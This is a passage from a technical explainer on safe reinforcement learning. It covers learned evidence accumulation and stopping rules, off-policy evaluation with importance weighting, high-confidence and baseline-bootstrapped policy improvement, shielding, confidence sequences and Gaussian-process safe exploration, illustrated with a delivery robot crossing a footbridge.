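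*Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection* (Bogacz, Martin Moraud and colleagues, 2016) describes the arithmetic such a circuit could perform. In its example, a rat hears a series of tones and must press one of two levers. A low tone sounds in 70% of intervals when the left lever is rewarded and in 30% when the right one is. For each lever, neurons in the cortex add the logarithm of the latest tone's probability to a running total. Two nuclei of the basal ganglia compute the logarithm of the sum over both levers, and the output nuclei subtract it from each total. The result is the logarithm of the probability that each lever is correct, and the rat presses a lever once its probability is high enough. The calculation works only because the inputs are logarithms of probabilities, a condition that also matters for the module.

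Neuroscientists still disagree about how the circuit works. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action* describes a classic theory in which the direct and indirect pathways oppose each other, and a newer one in which the indirect pathway suppresses competing actions. The argument for the module therefore has to be based on how well it performs.

### The mode-estimation task

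Agarwal and colleagues tested the module on a guessing game. At the start of each episode, the environment picks a hidden number from 0 to 9. At each step, the agent sees that number with probability 1 − ε and otherwise sees one of the other nine at random. The agent can guess at any time, and a guess ends the episode. A correct guess on the first step earns 30, and the reward falls by 1 for each further step. A wrong guess or a failure to guess within 30 steps earns −30.

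The paper compares four agents. The first used the best of ten fixed thresholds for each noise level ε, chosen by simulating 10,000 episodes at each threshold. The second learned its threshold but received its evidence as a count of how often each number had appeared. The third received each number as a four-digit binary code and had to learn both the evidence function and the threshold. The fourth, a recurrent network, received the same code but had no accumulator. It carried a memory from one step to the next and had eleven actions: the ten guesses and "do nothing". Each learning agent trained for 50,000 episodes. The last row of the table gives the average reward for naming the first number seen, which follows from the rules of the game.

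| Agent | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 25 | 18.4 | −8.2 |
| Learned threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 17.4 | −13.7 |
| Learned evidence and threshold | 29.7 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | −25.2 |
| Recurrent network with "do nothing" | 30 | 26.9 | 7.5 | −23 | −30 |
| Naming the first number | 30 | 18 | 6 | −6 | −18 |

At a noise level of 0.6, the module made a large difference. The agent that learned only its threshold came within 1 point of the best fixed threshold. The agent that also had to learn what counts as evidence scored 4.9 points lower than that agent, but still 35.5 points higher than the recurrent network, which had the same inputs.

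At 0.8 the results are much weaker. The agent that learned both parts scored −25.2, which is worse than naming the first number and slightly worse than the −24 earned by guessing at random. A correct guess always earns at least 31 more than a wrong one, so this agent was right in at most about 15% of episodes. By the same reasoning, even the best fixed threshold led to a correct guess in at most about 70% of episodes.

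Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network failed because waiting is hard for a network to represent. It would have to answer "do nothing" to a number several times and then switch to naming that number the next time it appeared. The scores support this only in part. At a noise level of 0.2 the network scored 26.9, so it must have waited, because guessing at once earns 18 at best. At 0.8 it had learned to wait but not to stop waiting. It scored −30, which is lower than random guessing and practically impossible without running out of time in almost every episode.

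The discount factor may explain this. In training, all the agents discounted later rewards by 5% per step. The penalty for running out of time came about 30 steps later, so it counted as less than 7, while the penalty for an immediate wrong guess counted in full. For an agent that had not yet learned to combine several numbers, running out of time was therefore much better than naming the first number at a noise level of 0.8, about as good at 0.6, and worse at 0.4. The recurrent network's scores fit this pattern, as they were close to the last row of the table at 0.4 and far below it at 0.6 and 0.8. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the agents with accumulators trained under the same discount.

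### Whether the module makes the agent safe

The paper's title refers to safe reinforcement learning, and its conclusion recommends the module for situations in which a bad decision has severe consequences, but the experiments support a narrower claim.

The preference ρ looks like a probability, but in the agents that receive ready-made evidence it isn't one. Suppose number i has appeared cᵢ times. Each appearance is 9(1 − ε)/ε times as likely if i is the hidden number as it is if some other number is. The true probability that i is the hidden number is therefore

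exp(w·cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·cⱼ), with w = ln( 9(1 − ε)/ε ).

The correct weight w is 1.79 at a noise level of 0.6 and 0.81 at 0.8, but the module gives every appearance a weight of 1. If one number has appeared five times, two others once each, and the rest not at all, the module's preference for the leading number is 92% at any noise level. Its true probability is 99.8% at a noise level of 0.6 and 83% at 0.8, so the module is underconfident in the easier environment and overconfident in the harder one.

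Within one noise level, tuning the threshold makes up for most of this error, which is why the learned thresholds still scored well. But if an agent with a tuned threshold moves to a noisier environment, the same preference means a larger risk, and the module does not detect the change. The agent that learns its own evidence function could in principle find the right weights, but it learns only from the reward, and Agarwal and colleagues did not check its preferences against how often it was right.

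The game also has no safe default. Because running out of time is penalized as heavily as a wrong guess, an agent at the last step should guess however unsure it is. For the robot, this would make turning back as bad as falling into the river. If running out of time carried no penalty, the agent should guess at step t only if its probability of being right exceeded 30/(61 − t). This threshold rises from 50% at the first step to 97% at the last, because the reward for a right guess shrinks while the penalty for a wrong one stays the same. The agent would need more evidence as time passed and would often do best not to guess at all. The experiments didn't test whether a trained agent can learn to hold back in this way.

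The learned threshold could not have followed such a schedule either, because the network that sets it receives only the latest number, which carries no information about how much time is left.

Waiting also has no effect on the game beyond the lost reward. The hidden number stays the same and the agent's situation never gets worse, so the results don't show how a robot would perform if the river rose while it deliberated. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the task has no transitions between states and name tasks with transitions as their next step.

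Finally, the module puts no limit on the error rate. Training selects the threshold that earns the most reward, which at a noise level of 0.8 led to failure in at least 30% of episodes. A stopping rule can supply such a limit even when it relies on a learned component. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) trains a classifier to tell the possibilities apart and uses its outputs to build a running measure of evidence. The agent stops when that measure reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the builder permits, chosen in advance and independently of reward. The paper proves that the test keeps the error rate within this limit, and that it is certain to stop when there is something to find, provided that the classifier can separate the possibilities in a sense the paper defines.

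### Recurrent networks that learned to wait

*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary recurrent networks can learn to wait without a built-in accumulator. The agents watched a video of seven dots and had to decide whether the dots were drifting left or right. On each frame, a dot either moved in the true direction or jumped to a random place. The share of dots that moved together varied between trials, from 0% to 100%. At every step the agent could answer "left", answer "right" or wait. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or waiting earned 0.

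Wispinski and colleagues built a motion detector by hand to judge whether the agents were combining evidence over time. The detector answered after a fixed number of steps and was right 80.3% of the time after one step, 86.2% after two and 89.1% after three. The trained agents averaged 93.3%. All ten training runs exceeded the detector's one-step accuracy, beginning after roughly a million steps of experience.

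An agent can pass 80.3% without accumulating evidence. Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents without recurrence, which had no memory beyond the last four frames. These agents also passed 80.3%, and learned faster than the recurrent ones. They waited for one unusually clear burst of motion and answered based on that alone, which works better than answering at an arbitrary moment.

In the recurrent agents, the activity of many network units climbed gradually during a trial, and faster when the motion was stronger, whereas in the agents without recurrence it jumped only on the step before the answer. A climbing signal can accompany a decision without causing it. *Reward-driven changes in striatal pathway competition shape evidence evaluation in decision-making* describes an experiment in which monkeys judged moving dots just as well after researchers had inactivated a brain area known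 for such signals. But the gradual climb disappeared when Wispinski and colleagues removed the recurrence, which is good evidence that the network's memory produces it.

Noise in training also mattered. Agents trained only on perfectly coherent dots did no better on the noisy test, on average, than the one-step detector. A second look would never have helped them in training. Builders who train an agent in a clean simulator should therefore not expect it to wait for evidence in a noisy world.

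The discount factor controlled how long the agents waited. With a discount factor of 0.99, an answer one step later is worth 1% less, so another look is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 1% of its current value. Agents with higher discount factors answered more slowly and more accurately. A builder can easily adjust the discount factor, but it sets how much value an answer loses with delay, not a permitted error rate.

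The recurrent agents' activity when they answered was most consistent with a threshold that fell during the trial. A falling threshold suits the task partly because each trial has a time limit and a wrong answer is no worse than not answering. Difficulty also varies, so an agent that is still unsure after a long look probably has a trial with weak motion, where looking longer would help little. This strategy makes sense for maximizing reward, but it means that the agent acts on the least evidence in the hardest cases. The agents failed to answer in only 0.35% of trials, even though the dots had no common direction at one of the seven difficulty levels.

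A second version of the task let the agents answer by moving a simulated arm to one of two targets. The agents kept weighing evidence while the arm moved and sometimes switched targets halfway, which corrected more errors than it caused. An agent can act while still waiting for evidence if it can reverse the action until the last moment. The agents' predictions of their own reward were lower on hard trials, much like people's confidence ratings after a similar task. An agent could use such predictions to decide when to hand over to a mentor, though Wispinski and colleagues did not use them for that.

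Song and colleagues came closer to testing a safe default. In one of their tasks, also based on judging motion, the network sometimes had a "sure" option that gave 0.7 of the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer earned nothing, so the best rule is to take the sure option whenever confidence is below 70%. The networks took it more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When they declined it, they were right more often than on trials that did not offer it, which indicates that they were responding to their own uncertainty on each trial. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 30 times the reward for a correct one, the network should decline the sure option only when it is at least 99% confident. None of these experiments tested a network's judgement at that level.

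### Why the studies disagree

Agarwal and colleagues used a small recurrent network of an old type, with 25 units and no gates. Wispinski and colleagues used 128 long short-term memory units, whose gates let the network keep information over many steps, and Song and colleagues also used gated units. Such choices can decide whether a recurrent agent works. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) examined why earlier studies had found recurrent agents to be poor at tasks with hidden states. When they chose the architecture, learning algorithm and memory length carefully, their version beat more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. They also found that giving the agent its previous rewards could raise its score by up to 30%. Wispinski and colleagues' agents received their previous action and reward at each step, but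 Agarwal and colleagues' network did not.

Ni and colleagues also report that learning suffers when the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward share one memory. This finding fits less well. Agarwal and colleagues' network shared its memory in this way, but so did Wispinski and colleagues' network, which learned to wait.

Training length is harder to compare because an episode of the guessing game lasts between 1 and 30 steps, so 50,000 episodes could amount to anything from 50,000 to 1.5 million steps. A network that guesses early trains for a number of steps near the bottom of that range, well below the million that Wispinski and colleagues' agents needed. Song and colleagues' networks reached their target in about 7,000 trials, but each trial lasted hundreds of steps, so they also needed roughly a million steps. Most of those trials included a signal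 for when to answer. The network also learned a further version in which it had to choose when to answer.

The tasks also differ in how soon waiting increases reward. In the dot task, one step of evidence gives 80% accuracy, and each further step adds a few percentage points, so an agent that happens to wait slightly longer gets slightly more reward. In the guessing game at a noise level of 0.6, the first number is right 40% of the time. Waiting for a second number and naming the more frequent one is also right 40% of the time, because when the two differ the agent can only guess between them. The agent loses a point by waiting for the second number, and its accuracy doesn't improve until it learns to guess when the numbers agree and keep waiting when they differ.

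An untrained network will rarely discover waiting by chance. If it picks among eleven actions at random, it has less than a 1% chance of waiting even two steps, so it almost never makes a well-informed guess. Agarwal and colleagues also gave the recurrent network a strong bonus for random behaviour, ten times the one they gave the agent that learned only its threshold. An agent with an accumulator explores by trying different thresholds, and a high threshold automatically produces a long wait. The accumulator's main advantage is probably that it makes waiting easy to discover. Neither group tried its network on the other's task, so it is still unclear how much each of these differences matters.

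### Waiting without looking

In *Let it Cook* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), the purpose of learned waiting is instead to save computation and effort by having the agent make as few decisions as possible without doing its task any worse. The agent can commit to waiting for a set number of steps, but it observes nothing during that time and therefore gathers no evidence.

The agent estimates the future task reward and the number of future decisions for each option. It first discards every option whose estimated task reward is more than a tiny tolerance below the best, then picks the one with the fewest estimated decisions from the rest. This gives task reward strict priority, so the builder doesn't have to set a penalty for waiting.

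How much an agent can wait depends on the task. In a version of the video game Pong, an ordinary agent took 94 steps to win a point and made a decision at each step. When Watson and colleagues trained a second policy that could either run this agent or wait, the number of decisions fell to about 30 and the time to win stayed almost the same. In a cooking task of 33 steps, the agent waited twice, for five steps each time, and made 25 decisions. It could have waited longer while the soup cooked, but it used the time to fetch a dish. In a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, even short waits slowed the agent down.

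Watson and colleagues also tried a simpler method, subtracting a fixed penalty for every decision. With a well-chosen penalty, this could do better than strict priority, and in Pong it reached 23 decisions without a pretrained agent. With a badly chosen penalty, the agent stopped doing its task. In a task that required two soups, a penalty equal to that for one time step slowed the agent from 69 steps to about 72, but a penalty five times as large made it wait for all 200 steps without finishing. Developers who try to make an agent cautious by simply rewarding it for holding back face the same risk.

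Watson and colleagues expect their method to work only when the agent can observe everything relevant to the task. Their cooking agent sees exactly how many steps the soup still needs, so it can safely stop observing. The robot at the footbridge has no such countdown. It would learn nothing about the planks by waiting without observing, and it would need a default that stays safe for the whole wait without anyone checking.

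## Checking a new policy on recorded data before using it

Suppose training has produced a new policy for the delivery robot while the old one is still in use. The builder could test the new policy by running it and counting its failures, but each test delivery could end with a robot in the river. To show with 95% confidence that the policy fails less than once in 1,000 deliveries, the builder needs 2,995 deliveries without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 299 crossings for a collapse rate of 1%. If the policy really fails once in 100 deliveries, the builder can expect to lose a robot after about 100 deliveries.

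Good policies can fail this test too. A policy that fails once in 10,000 deliveries is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 deliveries. A test that allows one failure takes about 4,740 deliveries.

The old policy has already made many deliveries, and using its records adds no risk. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform, using the records of another policy.

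### Reweighting old episodes

The basic method is importance weighting, which counts a recorded episode more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce it. Suppose the old policy picks the footbridge at random on 10% of deliveries and the new one would pick it on 50%. Each crossing then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each trip by road gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

Say the records hold 900 trips by road, which earned 0.6 each, and 100 crossings, of which 95 earned 1 and five earned nothing because the robot turned back halfway. The weighted average is

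(95 × 5 × 1 + 900 × 0.56 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.775.

This matches what the new policy would earn at the recorded success rates, where half its deliveries would average 0.95 and the other half would earn 0.6. The old policy averaged 0.635.

When an episode has several steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The builder can therefore evaluate the new policy without knowing the dynamics, as long as the old policy's action probabilities are on record.

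The product is also the method's main weakness. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by coin toss and the new one always takes the left-hand action. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the new policy throughout. That episode has a ratio of 2 at each step, so it gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and all the others get a weight of zero. With 10,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that none matches and the estimate is exactly zero. The estimate is right on average only because the rare matching episodes make it enormous. Bongers, a researcher at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, calls this the "curse of horizon" because the overlap between two policies can shrink exponentially as episodes get longer.

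Actions that the old policy never took are a separate problem, because no weight can make up for a missing record. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) develops a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected reward from weighted episodes. If rewards are never negative, missing actions make the estimate too low, which errs on the safe side. But estimating expected harm with the same weights counts harm from missing actions as zero, which makes the new policy look safer than it is.

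### Switching only when a lower bound beats the old policy

The same three researchers turned the bound into a decision rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The builder chooses a minimum performance, usually that of the old policy, and a permitted error probability δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the episodes for training and keeps the rest for a single test.
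2. It searches the training episodes for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those it expects to pass the test.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on that one policy's reward from the test episodes.
4. It returns the policy if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

The recorded data is split into one part for finding a policy and another for testing it, because a search that tries many policies on the same data will find some that look good only by chance. Testing just two policies on the same episodes can double the error rate.

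For the lower bound, the algorithm scales each episode's reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the episode's weight and cuts the result off at a ceiling c. Cutting off can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. If m is the average of the n cut-off values and s² is their variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true reward ≥ m − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

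With the robot's 1,000 deliveries as the test episodes, δ = 5% and c = 5 (the largest possible weight), the average is 0.775, but the bound is only 0.61. This is below the old policy's 0.635, so the robot keeps it. With 2,000 deliveries in the same proportions, the bound is 0.67 and the robot switches. If c had to be a million, as in the 20-step example, the bound's last term alone would be about 860 with 10,000 episodes, even though the reward can't exceed 1.

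Bounding a rare harm takes far more data. If none of the recorded deliveries did any harm, an upper bound of the same form, applied to weighted harm, needs about 43,000 recorded deliveries to show that the new policy does harm less than once in 1,000 deliveries. That is 14 times as many as the direct test needs, but using recorded deliveries doesn't expose anyone to the new policy.

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and an advertising task built from a large company's data. On the hill task, the algorithm with the strict bound never changed the policy after 50 episodes, but it did improve the policy with 900. Two looser bounds, one based on the normal distribution and one on resampling the data, needed fewer episodes but rest on assumptions that are usually false. In repeated use on the three tasks, the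 algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in less than 0.6% of cases, against a permitted 5%. This is reassuring about safety, but it also means even the looser bounds were cautious on these tasks. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic, and says that practitioners use normal approximations instead.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

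High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes an algorithm that makes the choice separately for each action in each state. If the records contain an action fewer than N times in a given state, the new policy must take it there with the same probability as the old policy. The algorithm gives the remaining probability to whichever action recorded at least N times in that state looks best in a model estimated from the records.

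Suppose the robot can also use a ferry, and the records cover 30 frosty mornings: 21 trips by road, six by ferry and three over the footbridge. The old policy's probabilities were 70%, 20% and 10%, and N is 5. The footbridge keeps its 10% because three crossings is fewer than N, even if all three went perfectly. If the ferry looks better than the road, the new policy gives it the other 90%.

The old policy is therefore the safe default wherever there is little evidence, so the robot keeps its bad habits along with its good ones. If frost makes the footbridge deadly, the robot will still cross it on 10% of frosty mornings under the new policy. A variant of the algorithm can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. This variant has no proven guarantee, but in experiments it was usually safer than the original.

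The guarantee for the main algorithm is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is no more than ε below the old one's, where

ε = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) ) − G.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and G is the new policy's advantage over the old one in the estimated model. Unlike with importance weighting, the amount of data needed doesn't grow exponentially with episode length, but the constants are very large. Laroche and colleagues' first test was a grid of 25 states with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. At N = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term of the formula is 128. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each state-action pair. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at the settings they used, and the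 evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured both the overall average performance and the average over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the records beat the old policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that the records held only one or two examples, and the learner based its plan on one that happened to turn out well. With baseline bootstrapping, which follows the old policy for actions recorded fewer than N times in a given state, even the worst 1% of runs matched or beat the old policy, apart from slight losses with a low N and only ten episodes. A rival method that planned for the worst case everywhere learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the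 goal.

A version with a neural network flew a simulated helicopter. It can't count exact repeats of a state in this task, so it counts similar states according to their distance. On average, it did better than the old policy, while ordinary deep learning from the same records did worse. At N = 8 or more, it also did better than the old policy in the worst 10% of runs.

### Newer methods

Two papers relaxed the original requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed count with a limit on how far the policy may change, and this limit tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves a guarantee for cases where the algorithm has to estimate the old policy's probabilities because nobody recorded them.

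More recently, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, aim to reduce the data needed by pooling records from different states when the builder knows that the same probabilities govern them. For example, if every bridge in town has planks from the same mill, crossing one gives evidence about all of them. They also discard actions that cannot be part of a best policy whatever the unknown probabilities are. On some tasks, these steps cut the data needed by a factor of 100 or more. However, pooling lets one unlucky estimate mislead the agent in many states at once, and in three of the five test environments the worst runs did worse than the old policy.

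The formal guarantees remain loose. Engelen and colleagues use a bound from *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023), which they call the best known. With N = 200 and δ = 5%, it permits a loss of 41 in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. If each round is worth one point either way, that is more than the 40-point difference between winning every round and losing every round. Engelen and colleagues note that researchers often choose N by hand and then calculate the permitted loss.

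Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that baseline bootstrapping only promises a policy about as good as the old one, and merely assumes that the old one is safe. They add a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions from both policies:

1. The builder lists the unsafe states, the target states and the transitions that are possible at all.
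2. The algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for the probability of each transition.
3. For each action, it finds the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible behaviour afterwards.
4. It removes the action if the chance of failure exceeds a limit, which was 20% in three of the four test environments and 1% in the fourth.

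With high probability, every action the shield allows is within the limit in the true environment, provided that each state has at least one such action. But the limit doesn't apply to the policy's total risk, because the shield's calculation leaves out risks already taken and assumes the safest behaviour from then on. Under a 20% limit, for example, an agent could take ten actions in a row that each carry a 10% immediate risk, as long as a safe way forward remains after each. It would then have a 65% chance of ending up in an unsafe state. Galesloot and colleagues chose this simplification to keep the computation manageable.

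The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest environment tested, a maze with two moving ghosts and 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal, which is appropriate caution given how little they knew.

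Most current methods for learning from recorded data use neural networks and don't check each policy against a confidence bound. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the common strategy as keeping the policy close to actions that the data support, or lowering the estimated value of actions that the data don't support. Both are softer forms of the rule about thin data. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add safety constraints in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. Their method raises reward where it estimates that the constraints can be met and reduces violations where it estimates that they can't. They report, as their main theoretical result, that errors in estimated values disturb training less than in a rival method. This makes learning more stable but doesn't put a limit on harm.

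Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extend safe policy improvement to agents that keep collecting data as they learn. They limit the ratio by which each update can change an action's probability. This also keeps importance weights small. If no ratio exceeds 1.1, for example, the weight of a 20-step episode can't exceed about 6.7. They prove that repeated updates never make the policy worse and eventually reach the best one, but the proof assumes finitely many states and exact knowledge of how good each action is under the current policy. For policy evaluation, *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to compute confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together.

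### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

The old policy keeps producing records, so a builder whose first test is inconclusive will want to wait a week and test again. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies only to a single sample size chosen in advance. Each further look is another chance for the interval to miss, and a builder who stops at the first favourable result may stop on one of these misses. For normally distributed data and evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one miss is 14% after five looks and 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

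One remedy is to add up the error probabilities of the individual tests. Thomas and colleagues also proposed Daedalus, which repeats their test as new episodes arrive, and claimed that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

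E-values are a better remedy. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from data that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the bankroll ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting continues. The likelihood ratio in the robot's tapping test is an e-value, so the robot could check it after every tap.

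The same idea repairs the direct test. To test the hypothesis that the new policy fails at least once in 1,000 deliveries, the builder bets that it fails only once in 10,000. Each safe delivery multiplies the bankroll by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. The builder can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence when the bankroll reaches 20, which takes 3,327 deliveries without a failure. Each failure adds about 2,560 deliveries. With no failures, the betting test needs 11% more deliveries than the fixed test, but it lets the builder check the result after every delivery and continue after a failure. Betting that the policy never fails would reduce the number to 2,995, the same as the fixed test, but a single failure would then permanently reduce the bankroll to zero.

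### Confidence sequences for policies

A confidence sequence extends this from testing one hypothesis to estimating a quantity. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that satisfies

P( the true value lies in [Lₜ, Uₜ] for every t ) ≥ 1 − α.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the true value at every time t, whereas an ordinary interval has this guarantee only for a single t. One way to build the sequence is to run a separate bet against every possible value and keep the values whose bets haven't yet grown to 1/α times the starting stake. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for transition probabilities, so that an agent can stop learning about its environment whenever its estimates are good enough.

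Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-Policy Confidence Sequences*, built such sequences from the records of another policy. They applied them to "gated deployment", in which a new policy has to prove itself on the old one's records before it replaces it. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) removed the need to know the largest possible weight in advance. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, extends the approach to a choice among m policies. The algorithm drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound, and with probability at least 1 − α it never drops the best one. If the best policy leads the runner-up by Δ, the number of records needed grows roughly as

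( ln m + ln ln(1/Δ) ) / Δ².

Doubling the number of candidates therefore adds little to the data needed, but halving the lead roughly quadruples it. Molitor's method also uses a model that predicts rewards, which can narrow the intervals. The intervals remain valid even if the model is wrong, because the guarantee relies on the recorded action probabilities, not on the model. The guarantee does require that the old policy sometimes take every action a candidate might take, and that each policy's value stay constant over time.

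These three papers cover only single-step decisions, which don't require multiplying weights across steps. Bongers and two colleagues derived confidence sequences for the general case, in which actions affect later states. In a grid game, they compared a confidence sequence with an ordinary interval as the number of recorded games grew. The ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes. Over many repetitions, the chance that the confidence sequence had missed it at least once so far stayed within the permitted error rate.

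The sequences in this work, which was still in progress in 2026, are asymptotic, meaning they rely on averages being close to normally distributed, which is true only for large samples. Bongers explains that exact sequences often need assumptions too restrictive for general reinforcement learning. Relying on the asymptotic approximation is a serious limitation for a safety decision. Long episodes produce a few huge weights among many tiny ones, so the average may take a very long time to become close to normally distributed, and the data may not include a rare disaster.

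*AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating game-playing agents, uses an asymptotic sequence for a quick first indication and a wider, exact sequence as the certificate. The exact sequence is available only if the evaluator can justify, without relying on the results themselves, a limit on how extreme a single result can be.

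## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

An agent can't use records alone to certify an action that nobody has taken, so it must collect some of the evidence itself. It can start with behaviour it knows is safe, measure how close that behaviour comes to causing harm, and use the measurements to certify slightly different behaviour. The behaviour certified so far makes up its safe set. The agent stays inside this set and gradually enlarges it using what it measures there.

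### Certifying one speed from another

Suppose the delivery robot has crossed a sound footbridge at 2 km/h, and its builder wants it to go faster. The deck sways during a crossing, and too much sway would tip the robot into the river. The safety margin is how many centimetres the sway stays below the dangerous level. At 2 km/h the robot measures a margin of 1.0 cm, give or take 0.2 cm. An engineer has established that the margin changes by at most 0.5 cm for each 1 km/h change in speed.

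The true margin at 2 km/h is therefore at least 0.8. Even if it shrinks at the fastest possible rate, it can't reach zero until the speed has risen by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 km/h, so one measurement certifies every speed up to 3.6 km/h. In general, a test at x certifies x′ if

l(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0,

where l(x) is the lower confidence bound on the margin at x, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most the margin can change per unit of distance.

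The robot next crosses at 3.6 km/h and measures a margin of 0.9. With the same uncertainty, this certifies another 1.4 km/h, up to 5.0. The margin there is only 0.5, so the next step is 0.6 km/h. The steps shrink as the robot approaches the danger. Repeating a measurement can extend the certified range further. If more crossings at 5.0 km/h reduce the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.05, the range extends to 5.9 km/h instead of 5.6.

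Now suppose the bridge resonates between 6.5 and 8 km/h, so it sways dangerously at those speeds but not at 9 km/h. The robot could accelerate on the bank and cross safely at 9 km/h, but it will never certify that speed. A test certifies a speed only if the margin can't reach zero anywhere between the tested speed and that one. Any test below 6.5 km/h that certified 9 km/h would also certify 7 km/h, which is unsafe, so no such test exists if L is correct. *BOATS* (2024), which is about controlling unstable combustion, describes the same limitation when the safe settings form separate regions and the agent starts in only one of them. To certify 9 km/h, the robot needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a builder who has already tested that speed.

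### Gaussian processes

The rule above uses one measurement at a time and assumes that the margin always falls as fast as it can. A Gaussian process combines all the measurements. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the values at two points vary together. Given some measurements, the process yields a mean and a variance for the function's value at every other point.

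For a single measurement y at x₀, with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of σ², the formulas at a point x are

mean = k(x, x₀)·y / (1 + σ²) and variance = 1 − k(x, x₀)² / (1 + σ²).

Close to x₀, the kernel is near 1, so the mean is near y and the variance is small. Far from x₀, the kernel is near 0, so the mean and variance return to their prior values.

Suppose the kernel is exp(−distance²/8), the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and the measured margin is 1.0 at 2 km/h. If the robot uses the mean minus two standard deviations as its lower bound, the bound is 0.79 at 2 km/h, 0.43 at 2.5 and slightly below zero at 3, so the robot can go up to about 2.9 km/h. If it crosses at 2.9 and again measures 1.0, the certified range reaches 4.0 km/h. The second step is longer than the first because two equal readings suggest that the margin is changing slowly. These bounds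 depend on the kernel, and a kernel that assumes too much smoothness would make them too narrow.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned these ideas into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the option with the highest value of an unknown function f while testing only options where f is at least h, the safety threshold. It begins with a few options that are safe for certain, the seed set, and repeats four steps:

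1. It uses the Gaussian process to compute an interval for f at each option, and intersects this with the earlier intervals so that they never widen.
2. It adds every option that the Lipschitz rule certifies from an option already in the safe set.
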